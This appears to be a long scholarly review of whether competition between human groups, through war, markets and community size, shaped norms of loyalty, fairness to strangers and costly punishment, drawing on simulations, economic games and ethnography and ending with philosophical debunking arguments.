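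People who think the human past was peaceful often cite recent societies that do not fight. Glowacki replies that most of these were isolated or too weak to resist their neighbours. Five hundred miles of barren coast separated the Copper Inuit from the nearest other people, and Inuit who did have close neighbours often fought them, with many deaths. The Semai of Malaysia are a standard example of non-violence, but they live among militarily stronger farmers, and one Semai man told an ethnographer that if they had weapons, they would drive the Malays off their land. These cases weaken the argument for a peaceful past but do not show that it was violent. No forager band 50,000 years ago had farmers or states for neighbours, so recent foragers are a poor guide to whether people fought then.

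Glowacki also describes a kind of war that fits the model badly. In societies without chiefs or armies, the usual attack is a raid in which a few young men ambush one or two people and go home. Raiders rarely die, and they can win loot, captives or prestige. The rest of their group suffers most of the harm, because the victims' relatives will take revenge on any member of it, and people abandon good land near the border. These raiders benefit themselves and harm their group, whereas Choi and Bowles assume that fighters make a sacrifice for their group. That assumption fits pitched battles better. Foragers sometimes fought pitched battles, including one between two coalitions of Aboriginal Australians with around 700 combatants.

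Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Super-additive cooperation* that to tell whether war favoured loyalty, researchers would need to know which groups fought each other and who died, as well as how many people died. For example, loyal groups that mostly fought other loyal groups would have gained little from their loyalty.

### Repeated dealings and group rivalry

Efferson and colleagues tested two common explanations for why people cooperate with someone they will never meet again: misapplied reciprocity, left over from a time when people met repeatedly, and competition between groups. They simulated each separately and then both together, under 936 combinations of assumptions.

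The simulated players meet in pairs, and each has 1 unit. One player gives any part of it to the other, who receives double the amount. The second player can then give in return, and that gift doubles too. If both give their whole original unit, they end with 2 each, and if neither gives anything, they keep 1 each.

When the same partners play 100 rounds and groups do not compete, cooperation appears and then collapses. At first, players who open with a large gift and answer each gift with a larger one become common. Once nearly everyone gives nearly everything, small gifts are rare, so it hardly matters how a player would answer one. Those responses then drift at random, which allows what Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity to spread. An ambiguous player answers small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones, for instance 0.2 with 0.3 and 0.8 with 0.7. Players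 who always return less than they received then displace the ambiguous ones, and giving dies out. Extending the game to 1,000 rounds made almost no difference. Cooperation lasted only when the researchers ruled out ambiguous strategies in advance.

This is a serious problem for the theory of misapplied reciprocity. It is less of a problem for partner choice, because the simulation pairs players at random and gives them no way to leave a bad partner.

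Group competition alone also fails in most of the simulations. It produced cooperation only when three conditions held together:

- Few people moved between groups, so that the groups stayed different.
- The richer group was very likely to win.
- People moved before they cooperated and not afterwards. Otherwise they carried the gains away, and their old group was no stronger when it had to compete.

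Repeated dealings and group competition together produced much more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects, and under a much wider range of conditions, though not all. Repeated dealings make generosity worthwhile inside a group, but that generosity is unstable. Competition between groups stabilizes it, because groups where generosity has collapsed are poorer and tend to lose to more generous groups.

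The groups did not need to differ much. Only about 4–7% of the variation in strategies lay between them. If cooperation were only a cost to the cooperator, the condition *F*_ST > *c*/*b* would require a benefit at least 14 times the cost, but a gift in this game is worth only twice what it costs. The smaller benefit is enough because repeated dealings, like sanctions, make cooperation advantageous within the group.

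Players in the combined simulation treat outsiders differently, opening with small gifts and returning less than they receive. Efferson and colleagues looked for the same pattern among the Ngenika and the Perepka, two farming peoples in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. The two groups live about 30 km apart, and nobody remembered any fighting between them. In the experiment, 143 people played the game once, anonymously, knowing only their partner's group. Each had 5 kina, about half a good day's wage.

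The odds of a larger opening gift were about six times as high when the partner came from the player's own group. Second players said in advance how they would respond to every possible gift. They tended to give back more than they received when the partner was from their own group, and less when the partner was an outsider. Of the three simulated histories, only the combined one reliably predicted this. But a norm of generosity to one's own group would produce the same behavior whatever the norm's origin, so the experiment is better evidence of how people treat outsiders now than of how they came to do so.

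It is also evidence of parochialism rather than hostility, because players could withhold money from an outsider but could not harm one. An earlier third-party punishment experiment in Papua New Guinea, which Choi and Bowles cite, allowed harm. When a divider was ungenerous to a member of the observer's own language group, observers punished the divider more severely if the divider was from another group.

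### What war does to the people who live through it

Studies of recent wars first suggested that violence makes people kinder, at least to those around them. After Sierra Leone's civil war of 1991 to 2002, people from households that had suffered violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely than others to attend community meetings. In a game played eight years after the violence, victims were 23 percentage points less selfish than non-victims towards people from their own village, but not towards people from a distant one.

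Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016), in *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, combined the data from 16 such papers. Exposure to war raised an overall index of cooperation by 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. In experimental games, the increase was about 0.25 standard deviations towards members of one's own group and a statistically insignificant 0.04 towards outsiders, though only four of the estimates from games concerned outsiders. Trust did not change. Bauer and colleagues saw some reason for optimism about recovery after wars but warned that people might become more parochial.

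*Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló, 2025), a review with ten times as many studies, has since overturned the optimistic part. It reanalysed the original data from 172 studies in more than 50 countries. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Its last column covers only studies with experimental or quasi-experimental designs, which use something outside people's control, such as a lottery, to give better evidence of cause and effect.

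| Effect of exposure to wartime violence on | All studies | Stronger designs only |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | about 0 | about 0 |
| Trust in people generally | about 0 | about 0 |
| Altruism | 0.05 (not significant) | negative (not significant) |
| Taking part in social groups | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Antagonism towards wartime enemies | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Feeling threatened by them | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Distrusting or discriminating against them | 0.06 | 0.02 (not significant) |
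| Identifying with one's own side | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Trusting one's own side | 0.05 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Voting for one's own side | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The gain in social participation may be partly an artefact, because it lost statistical significance when Barceló corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The increase in antagonism towards former enemies remained significant after the same correction. Barceló standardised exposure as well as outcomes, while Bauer and colleagues compared exposed people with unexposed ones, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable.

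The two reviews also differ on which response to an unfair offer is prosocial. Bauer and colleagues counted punishing it, while Barceló counted accepting unequal offers, in a category called normative prosociality. The effect of war on that category was −0.09 and marginally significant. Part of that decline could mean that people who had lived through war were readier to punish unfairness, but it is hard to say with only ten studies in the category.

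The clearest test comes from Turkey, whose army has fought the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in the south-east since 1984. A lottery decided where conscripts served, within their branch and occupation, and sent about a quarter of them to conflict areas. *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?* (Kibris and Cesur, 2022) used a survey of 5,024 former conscripts who lived far from the fighting. It measured each man's exposure by the number of combatants killed in his district while he served there.

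Exposure to heavy fighting did not increase voting or membership of parties and community organisations. Men who had served where fighting was heaviest scored 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of animosity, which included opposition to peace talks, support for military solutions and aversion to minority neighbours. They also placed themselves 0.3 standard deviations further to the right politically. The effects were much the same among men who had left the army at least 20 years earlier. The men had gone home to peaceful towns, so neither rebuilding a ruined community nor continuing danger can explain their attitudes. Combat may not be the whole cause, because Kibris and Cesur could not rule out that life in an army at war had hardened even men who never came under fire.

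### From a lifetime to many generations

All of these studies compare people who saw more of a war with people who saw less. Bauer and colleagues note that such comparisons cannot show what war did to a society as a whole. The comparisons also do not show whether the more loyal side won. If a war makes both sides more loyal, loyalty increases without selection between groups, as trust may have increased in competitive industries.

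There is an indirect connection, because if competition between groups shaped human psychology over a long period, people might have evolved to respond to war by drawing closer to their own group. Bauer and colleagues describe a cultural version of this theory, in which war strengthens people's attachment to all of their group's norms, including religious norms unrelated to fighting. The Turkish results partly fit this, since Kibris and Cesur found that men exposed to war had more conservative norms.

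Two other findings fit an evolutionary explanation less well. Bauer and colleagues report that being a victim of crime increases cooperation about as much as being a victim of war, so the response may have little to do with conflict between groups. Barceló found no consistent increase in intolerance towards groups that had taken no part in the war. People who have lost friends or relatives may simply hate those they hold responsible, which needs no evolutionary explanation.

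### Competition can also reward peace

War harms even the groups that win. Glowacki argues that groups that keep the peace can get things they lack at home, such as tools, ochre, ritual knowledge, marriage partners, and a neighbour's water or grazing in a bad year. Groups lose more by fighting as they become more specialised. An ethnographer Glowacki quotes says that in the Solomon Islands, each side's desire for the other's goods kept long truces going despite the temptation to fight.

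Peace is nevertheless hard to keep, because any member of either group can end it. A young man who raids the neighbours gains prestige for himself but exposes his whole group to revenge. Glowacki compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. For peace to last, a group needs norms about how its members may treat outsiders, and it has to punish those who break them. If a group fines its own raider, the neighbours can also conclude that he broke its rules and that the rest of the group still wants peace.

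If competition between groups favours loyalty because it is useful in war, it should also favour norms that keep peace with other groups, at least where trade is worth more than plunder. Glowacki thinks that the conditions for lasting peace appeared only in the past 100,000 years and that peace probably coexisted with intermittent violence. The argument that competition favours peaceful norms rests on payoffs and ethnographic cases. It would be stronger with records of peaceful groups growing faster or attracting more imitators than their warlike neighbours. The argument that war produced loyalty has the same weakness.

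Loyalty is more likely than hostility to have spread through competition, because it helps a group in more kinds of competition. Efferson and colleagues' simulated contests could equally represent wars, rivalry over resources, or one culture displacing another. A group also needs its members' loyalty to keep a treaty, since somebody has to restrain the raiders. Hostility helps a group only in particular circumstances, such as when winners can take the losers' land, and the group loses any exchange it might have had with the people it attacks. War probably favoured hostile norms in some places, and the Turkana rule that permits raids on other peoples may be one such norm. But the Rendille approve of helping the Samburu, which suggests that loyalty and hostility need not occur together.

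## Did markets and large communities produce fairness to strangers and punishment of the unfair?

In a market town, people trade with strangers every day. A buyer who meets a grain seller only once has to trust that the scales are accurate. If both expect fair dealing, they check less and make deals that suspicion would have prevented. Henrich and colleagues therefore proposed that societies prospered and spread when their norms made strangers treat one another fairly. They predicted that people who depend on markets would share more with anonymous partners, and that people in larger communities would punish unfairness more. They also expected followers of Christianity and Islam to share more, because regular shared rituals and belief in divine punishment may encourage people to treat a wider community well.

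### Fairness in 15 populations

The researchers tested these predictions with 2,148 people in 15 populations, using the dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games with a day's local wage at stake. They measured market integration as the share of a household's calories that was bought rather than farmed, hunted or fished, averaged over the community. The Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, bought none of their food. The Tsimane of Bolivia bought 7%, Samburu herders in Kenya 69%, and participants in Missouri and the city of Accra all of it.

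Dictators gave an average of 26% of the stake in the least generous population and 47% in the most generous. Market integration accounted for 52% of the variation between population averages, but it predicted individuals' offers much less well. Even after adding religion, income, education and several other measures, Henrich and colleagues could account for only about 10% of the variation between these offers.

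The table gives their predictions for two people who are alike in age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. One follows a local religion and lives in a community that buys no food. The other is a Christian or a Muslim and lives in a community that buys all its food. The middle columns show how much more the second person is predicted to offer, in percentage points of the stake.

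| Game | Extra for markets | Extra for religion | Total | Range of population averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 17 | 6.4 | about 23 | 26–47% |
| Ultimatum | 9.8 | 10.4 | about 20 | 25–51% |
| Third-party punishment | 11 | 0.5 | about 11 | 20–43% |

In the dictator game, offers were 0.17 points higher for each extra percentage point of calories that people purchased, so the predicted difference between a population that buys none of its food and one that buys all of it is 17 points. When religion is included as well, the predicted difference is about as large as the gap between the least and most generous populations.

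Fear of punishment does not seem to explain the market effect, since the effect was largest in the dictator game, where nobody can punish. In the other two games, the effect hardly changed when the researchers controlled for how readily each population punished low offers. The researchers could not explain why offers usually fell when they added an observer who could punish the divider.

The Au of Papua New Guinea do not fit the pattern. They bought only 1% of their calories but made fairly high offers, as they had in an earlier round of the project. The researchers had added a second New Guinean people, the Sursurunga, to look into this, and they were unusual in the same way. Market integration accounts for 71% of the variation between populations if the Au are excluded, and 58% if the Sursurunga are excluded. Reporting these figures is reasonable because the researchers had deliberately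 sampled the exceptional region twice. But both peoples buy little and share generously, so markets are not the only source of generosity to anonymous partners.

The evidence for an effect of religion is much weaker. In most of the populations nearly everyone was Christian or Muslim, so the comparison depends on a small number of people in a few places, including all of the Hadza. When the researchers controlled for differences between continents, the effect of religion on offers disappeared, but the effect of markets remained. They call any conclusion about religion tentative.

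The games may also be a better fit for people who are used to markets. Henrich and colleagues chose cash partly because people associate it with market transactions and often use it to avoid a lasting relationship. A Hadza hunter who keeps most of the money in a game may still share meat with the whole camp. The results are therefore about norms for dealing with strangers, and people who live by markets may be no kinder to friends and relatives than foragers.

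### Did markets change the norms?

Trade may have made people fairer, or it may have grown where people were already fair. Enke (2023), in *Market Exposure and Human Morality*, tried to tell which was true using the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. Where people had money and traded with other communities, their stories gave more prominence to helping others, to trust and to moral rules that cover everyone. Enke then compared neighbouring societies, and used two features of geography that make trade more likely whatever people's morals are: closeness to old trade routes, and a varied local environment, which gives neighbours different goods to exchange.

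The results suggest that markets affect morals, though Enke describes the causal evidence as tentative. Folktales are also an indirect measure, since people can admire generosity in a story and still cheat a stranger. For *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, Devesh Rustagi collected data on people in rural Ethiopia and also found that exposure to markets strengthened civic values.

Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023), in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, gave 543 people in 13 Greenlandic villages a chance to gain by breaking a rule. They compared people within the same villages, which removes many differences between societies. Villagers who took part in the market economy behaved more honestly towards anonymous others than villagers who did not. Market participants were also equally honest towards people from their own village and people from elsewhere, while non-participants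 were more honest towards their own village.

Neighbours in a small Greenlandic village share a school, a church and a local government, so these can't easily explain the difference. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco also checked that income, childhood background and kinship did not account for it. But nobody assigned the villagers to their livelihoods at random, and honest people may find it easier to get and keep a job.

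### From markets to competition between groups

Even if markets make people fairer, fair societies may not have displaced unfair ones. Henrich and colleagues think their findings support the idea that norms that helped strangers deal with one another spread selectively. But they measured each population's norms and markets at about the same time, so they did not observe whether fair communities later grew, conquered their neighbours or attracted imitators. Their data also cannot distinguish competition from far-sighted decisions by leaders, which they list as another way such norms could have spread.

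The Greenlandic results suggest a simpler process. If people in one village differ according to how they earn a living, they may be learning fairness from their own dealings. A fisherman who sells bad fish loses his buyer, so he learns to deal honestly without any group failing or copying another. Enke's findings about trade routes fit this explanation as well as they fit cultural group selection.

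Competition between groups may still have mattered earlier, by spreading markets. Societies with markets often became richer and more powerful, and other societies copied them or fell under their rule. If buying and selling then taught each generation to deal fairly, people today would be fair partly because of group competition, even though no group won because its members were fair.

To tell these histories apart, researchers would need to know what a community's norms were before the market arrived. Cultural group selection predicts that communities with fair norms took up trade more successfully and then outgrew or influenced the others. If people instead learn fairness from trade, it should rise wherever a road or a market opens, even in places that started out unfair and that nobody imitates. So far, there is better evidence that markets make people fairer than that fair societies displaced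 unfair ones.

### Larger communities punish more

Henrich and colleagues measured punishment by each player's minimum acceptable offer, the lowest offer the player would not punish. Someone who punishes offers of 0 and 10% but not 20% has a minimum of 20%, and someone who never punishes has a minimum of 0.

Community size predicted these minimums well. The researchers' statistical model predicts that the most common minimum would be 0 in a community of 50 people, about the size of a foraging band, and 50% in a community of 5,000, where the typical player would punish anything short of an equal split. This held for both responders in the ultimatum game and observers in the third-party punishment game. The real communities ranged from 20 to 4,600 people, so the prediction for 5,000 goes slightly beyond the data.

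Market integration made no difference to punishment by observers, and in the ultimatum game people from communities with more trade were, if anything, more willing to accept low offers. Market integration and community size vary separately in this sample. The Gusii, farmers in Kenya, live in communities of about 4,000 people and buy 28% of their calories, while the Orma, Kenyan herders, live in communities of about 125 and buy 72%.

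The proposed reason is that reputation works less well in large groups. In a village of 50, everyone hears about a cheat and can refuse to help them next time, and people lose little by refusing. Such a village has 1,225 possible pairs of people, while a town of 5,000 has about 12.5 million, so most people in the town know nothing about how most others behave, and a cheat can keep finding people who haven't heard. Fairness then depends on people being willing to punish a cheat they may never meet again.

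This finding also counts against the theory of misapplied reciprocity. If instincts from small communities were enough to make people punish unfair strangers, people who still live in such communities should do so too, but they do so the least.

The causal direction is again uncertain. Henrich and colleagues cite ethnographic evidence that communities without effective ways of punishing split up when they reach about 300 people. Large communities may therefore punish more because the ones that didn't punish broke apart before they became large. If so, size did not produce the punishment. This would still be a form of competition between groups, even without war, because communities that punish would grow while others kept dividing.

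### Why would anyone pay to punish?

Everyone in a group benefits when somebody punishes a cheat, but only the punisher bears the burden. Each person therefore does best by letting someone else do the punishing. Economists call a person who cooperates but doesn't punish cheats a second-order free-rider.

Boyd and Richerson, in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, imagine a battle in which one of 300 warriors hangs back. His absence barely changes the chance of victory, but anyone who punishes him bears the full burden of doing so. Suppose the punisher loses 10 by making him fight next time, which is worth 300 to the group in total. Each warrior gains 1, so the punisher ends up 9 worse off. In a band of 20, the same total benefit would give each member 15, and the punisher would end up 5 better off. Self-interest can therefore explain punishment in a small band but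 not in a large war party.

People cooperated in large numbers long before they lived by buying and selling. In 1771 the explorer Samuel Hearne saw between 350 and 600 people driving caribou together in northern Canada. At one site in Colorado, foragers drove about 200 bison into a ravine 8,500 years ago, a hunt that archaeologists estimate took around 150 people. Boyd and Richerson looked specifically for such cases, so their examples don't show how common such cooperation was. A caribou drive also doesn't require fairness to anonymous strangers, since the hunters can see who is helping.

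Competition between groups is one possible solution to the puzzle. *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson, 2003) pointed out that people who punish violations give up less as violations become rare, while people who contribute still give up just as much.

Suppose that in a group of 100, each contributor gives up 10 units, and contributors who also punish give up 1 more for every shirker. A contributor gives up 10 more than a shirker for the contribution itself, however many people shirk. The extra amount a punisher gives up, compared with a contributor who never punishes, falls from 50 when there are 50 shirkers to 2 when there are 2, and to zero when there are none.

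Once nearly everyone obeys the norm, punishers do hardly any worse than second-order free-riders in their own group. Even weak competition between groups can outweigh this small disadvantage, because groups with more punishers cooperate more and win more often. In simulations by Boyd and his co-authors, competition sustained cooperation in much larger groups when people could punish than when they could not.

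This explains how punishment can last better than it explains how punishment begins. The first punishers in a group full of shirkers lose the most by punishing. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles based a later model, in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, on the observation that people often punish free-riders together. In the model, people signal that they are willing to punish and act only if enough others will join them. A lone punisher therefore loses little, and a group of punishers shares the burden.

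Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) also argue, in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, that a modest amount of punishment can produce a lot of cooperation without competition between groups.

### Groups that punish against groups that do not

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, had two kinds of group compete for members. Participants played many rounds of a public goods game, and before each round they chose between a group in which members could penalise one another and a group in which they could not. At first, most chose the group without penalties. By the end, almost everyone had moved to the group with penalties and was contributing heavily.

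This experiment is a small-scale version of competition through migration. It shows that a group with punishment can win such a competition, but not how a group would come to have punishment, because the experimenters supplied it. The participants also lost nothing by moving, whereas a herder who leaves his people loses relatives and allies.

Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, reasoned that if group competition had shaped punishment, people should punish free-riders more when their group faces a rival, but should not punish cooperators more. Both predictions held. As with the Paris experiment on trust, though, the players may have been responding only to the situation. A free-rider does more damage to a group that has to beat another one, so a sensible player has a better reason to punish, whether or not evolution shaped that response.

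The best-documented real-world case of such punishment is again the Turkana of Kenya. *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (Mathew and Boyd, 2011) covers 88 raids. A typical raiding party had several hundred warriors. Each warrior has about a 1% chance of dying on a raid, so he would have good reason to stay home if cowards did not face beatings and fines.

A coward's age-mates may take the trouble to beat him because others would disapprove if they did nothing. For *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, Mathew (2017) told Turkana adults short stories about a warrior who sees another man behave like a coward. They disapproved much more of a warrior who did nothing than of one who punished the coward appropriately. They disapproved even more of a warrior who punished too harshly or punished an innocent man.

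The Turkana also have rules about who may punish. Participants were more likely to call a punishment wrong if one man carried it out without consulting others, or if the punishers did not belong to the group responsible for punishing. They strongly disapproved of a man who hit back at his punishers, but less so if he had not deserved the punishment.

Such rules could largely solve the second-order problem, because anyone who refused to punish would lose standing. They would also make it easier for group competition to spread punishment, since punishers would no longer be at a disadvantage within their own group. The weak point is that the evidence comes from stories. Mathew found no reported case in which the Turkana had penalised a man for failing to punish. Such cases may be rare because most people comply, or because disapproval seldom leads to action.

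### Punishing the generous

Punishment helps a group only if it falls on the right people. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods game with students in 16 cities around the world. Players were in groups of four, and each had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a shared pool. After seeing what the others had contributed, each player could pay to reduce the others' earnings.

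Students in every city studied punished free-riders. In some cities, including Athens and Muscat, many also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. Some of it may be revenge, since someone punished for free-riding can guess that a high contributor was responsible.

The effect on cooperation was large. When players could punish each other, they contributed an average of 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston and less than 6 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar cheating.

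All 16 groups of students lived in large societies with markets, but the option to punish supports cooperation in some of these societies and does little to support it in others. Markets and large populations therefore do not seem to be enough to produce norms that direct punishment at cheats.

Mathew suggests that antisocial punishment is common in laboratories because most participants come from countries with police and courts, where informal rules about punishing have weakened. On a simple version of this idea, antisocial punishment should be most common where the rule of law is strongest, but Herrmann and colleagues found the reverse when they compared cities. However, all of their participants lived in states, so the study had no group like the Turkana for comparison.

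### Punishment outside the laboratory

The philosopher of economics Francesco Guala doubts that people outside experiments often accept a loss to punish others. In *Reciprocity* (2012), Guala accepts a narrow reading of the experiments, that they measure motives such as anger at unfairness. But Guala finds almost no field evidence for the wide reading, that they reproduce the process that keeps cooperation going in real life.

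The anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana. The punisher suffered some bad consequence in 8%, but this included losing a friend or seeing a member leave the group. Only 2% involved a physical confrontation, and none caused a serious injury. None of the episodes that went badly for the punisher involved food sharing or free-riding. Guala concludes that punishers suffered a material loss in practically none of the 171 episodes.

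A famous case from the Mbuti, who hunt with nets in the Congo Basin, shows that people can punish a cheat at almost no risk to themselves and even gain from it. A man named Cephu secretly set up his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal. The others mocked him, and one of them quietly suggested that he leave. The three or four families with him were too few to hunt alone, so he apologised and gave up the meat, which his critics ate. Later someone brought his family food.

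The Hadza avoid even this much conflict. When someone is lazy or stingy, they usually move camp and leave that person behind. This helps explain why people from very small communities punish so little in the games. In the ultimatum game, they cannot move away from a selfish partner as they normally would.

Punishing can also be dangerous for someone who acts alone. Most experiments do not let the target retaliate. In the few that do, targets take revenge for about a quarter of the punishments, and punishment no longer increases cooperation. Guala argues that real communities avoid such feuds by acting together, by relying on gossip, or by paying police and judges to punish.

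Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when outsiders earned money by punishing, the people they punished became less generous to others. Alam and Rai argue that people normally take punishment as a sign that their behaviour was wrong, but less so when the punisher profits. The groups in their experiments did not notice the problem and chose to pay for harsh punishment, which made them worse off.

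Several researchers who disagreed with Guala replied in *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*. Their best example is the Turkana, among whom a group of age-mates beats a coward. No single man takes much of a risk, but the group still spends time and may make an enemy. In *Strong reciprocity is real* (2012), a response to critics, Guala accepts that people are motivated to punish even at a loss to themselves. He denies only that such punishment has been shown to sustain cooperation when it is uncoordinated, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Turkana case is strong evidence that punishment can support cooperation among hundreds of people, but it offers little evidence that people punishing alone and anonymously, as in laboratory experiments, can do the same.

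In a later and much larger survey of ethnographers' reports, *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues coded 3,961 passages about 60 mostly non-industrial societies. They found third-party punishment, meaning punishment by outsiders, in about 94% of the societies and retaliation by victims in about 67%. Most of the third-party punishment was on behalf of the community in general rather than for relatives or friends. In early results from a follow-up study, 38% of such passages described punishment by institutions and 27% described it without them. The Ona of Tierra del Fuego, for example, had no courts but executed dangerous offenders on behalf of the community.

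These results contradict the view that only victims and their families punish in small societies. They are still consistent with Guala's argument, because Garfield and colleagues counted as punishment anything that left the offender worse off, including gossip and ridicule, whether or not the punisher lost anything by it.

Garfield and colleagues' results raise a problem for the claim that community size matters. When they considered size alone, the odds of a passage describing punishment on the community's behalf were about 19% higher if the community was one standard deviation larger. The association disappeared when they also accounted for kinship, farming methods, and how far a society had specialised occupations and political offices. That last measure was still associated with about 20% higher odds, although this estimate is uncertain too.

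Large villages may therefore punish more because they have chiefs, courts and officials, rather than because reputation works less well among many people. Ethnographers probably also write more about punishment where there are trials to watch, which would exaggerate the effect of institutions. Henrich and colleagues did not include a measure of political organisation in their analysis, so they could not rule out the institutional explanation. Researchers could test it by running the same games in villages of similar size with and without strong local courts.

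## Does an origin in competition count against a norm?

A debunking argument uses the causes of a belief to show that the people who hold it lack good grounds for it. For a norm that spread through competition between groups, the argument runs as follows:

1. People think the norm is right because groups that held it did better than groups that did not.
2. Whether a norm helps a group to compete has nothing to do with whether the norm is right.
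3. Therefore, the fact that people think the norm is right gives them no grounds for confidence in it.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, compares such a belief to one formed by tossing a coin. Anyone who learns about the coin should stop relying on the belief, but losing the grounds for it does not show that it is false. In one of Kahane's examples, which is close to cultural group selection, the philosopher Roger Crisp suggests that people value accomplishment for its own sake, apart from any pleasure it brings, only because early societies that did so fared better than others.

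Premise 1 has to mean that competition explains the belief so fully that good reasons played no part, because every belief has causes that have nothing to do with its truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017) argues that if people sometimes hold a moral view because they recognise good reasons for it, a purely scientific explanation of the view will be incomplete, as it would be for a mathematical belief.

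The premise is plausible for the Turkana rule that permits raids on other peoples. It is doubtful for fairness to strangers, which people may instead learn from trading.

### What Street, Singer and Greene try to undermine

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against a theory about morality rather than against particular norms. The theory is value realism, which holds that some things are right or good whatever anyone thinks about them, even after reflection. Street argues that natural selection gave our ancestors strong tendencies to put their own children before strangers, return favours and seek punishment for deliberate harm, and that these tendencies influenced the moral judgements people make today.

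Realists have to say how this history relates to moral truth. If there is no relation, people could have arrived at the truth only by luck. If there is a relation, it is presumably that ancestors who grasped moral truths left more descendants. Street thinks a simpler explanation works better. People who judged that they should return favours did return them, and this helped them survive and reproduce whether or not the judgement was true, much as it helps to pull one's hand away from a hot surface.

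Street concludes that realism is mistaken, and that moral truth depends in some way on people's own attitudes. One such view ties moral truth to the judgements people would still make in reflective equilibrium. Someone who accepts Street's argument can therefore go on believing in fairness. Street's examples concern genes, but cultural group selection would raise the same problem for realists, who would have to explain why conquest or faster growth should favour true norms.

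Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, argues against testing moral theories by people's intuitions. Most people say that it is right to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Singer explains that our ancestors lived in small groups where all violence was at close quarters, so pushing someone triggers an old emotional response and throwing a switch does not. He sees no moral importance in the difference between pushing and throwing a switch. He also traces ideas of fairness, cheating and deserved punishment to the exchange of favours among social animals, and suggests that rivalry between small groups could have favoured self-sacrifice where a group's culture rewarded it. He concludes that there is little point in building a moral theory to fit such judgements.

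Singer exempts one principle from debunking, that the good of any one person matters no more than the good of any other. Singer argues that evolution would not have favoured concern for all humanity, so this principle probably comes from reason. The exemption is doubtful. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, describes how universal benevolence could also have had an origin that undermines it. Enke's study of folklore also found that moral rules covering everyone were more prominent in societies that traded with outsiders, so impartial norms may have their own competitive history. Kahane thinks that if debunking arguments work at all, they require a radical revision of people's values, and nobody can use them to discard only the norms they already dislike.

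Greene (2014), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, argues against relying on gut reactions to new problems. Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings, which are fast and emotional, and a manual mode, which is slow and deliberate. The automatic settings work well only if trial and error has shaped them, through genes, culture or personal experience, so it would take what Greene calls a cognitive miracle for them to handle an unfamiliar problem well. Greene counts a problem as probably unfamiliar if it arose recently, as climate change did, or if people disagree about what to do even when they agree on the facts. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2013), Greene recommended thinking fast about problems within a small group and slowly about problems between groups.

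Greene counts culture as a source of trial and error, so competition between groups can sometimes count in a norm's favour. A rule about sharing wells that has survived many droughts has been through plenty of trial and error. But trial and error only makes a response better at whatever the trials reward. Humans have long experience of war, and hatred of the enemy may be very useful for winning wars without being right. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, also argues that the idea of an unfamiliar problem is too vague to use. Greene treats learning to drive as unfamiliar but fear of guns as something culture has taught us, although children grow up around cars and learn a good deal about them before they drive.

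### Three replies

Some philosophers reply that the argument commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its source. One writer has suggested that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if that is true, a critic still has to find fault with the reasons Marx gave.

Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science*, makes a similar objection to one of Greene's examples. A brother and sister who grew up apart fall in love and make sure that they will have no children with genetic diseases. Greene argues that if people's only reason for condemning the couple is an emotion that evolved to prevent such diseases, they should stop condemning them. Lott answers that the lack of any other reason is enough to reach that conclusion, without the evolutionary explanation. He adds that the explanation would not weaken a good reason to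 condemn incest if there were one.

Lott is right about norms that people can defend with reasons. But Kahane points out that moral reasons eventually run out, and people then rely on the feeling that something is simply right or wrong. The source of that feeling then matters because they have nothing else to go on. Someone can defend keeping a treaty by pointing to the lives it saves, but it is much harder to defend the view that an outsider's life is worth less, except by saying that it seems so. Reasons need checking too, because people may have invented them to protect a belief that competition had already produced.

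Another reply is that if a competitive origin discredits a norm, it should also discredit the thinking people use to assess norms, because competition presumably shaped the human capacity for reflection too. Street accepts much of this as a problem for realists. People can assess a moral judgement only by using other moral judgements, which Street compares to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

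The argument undermines itself if it is applied to every moral judgement. A person needs some idea of what is right to know that success does not depend on rightness, so premise 2 would itself depend on a moral judgement as suspect as the rest. An argument this broad also gives no reason to doubt hostility more than fairness.

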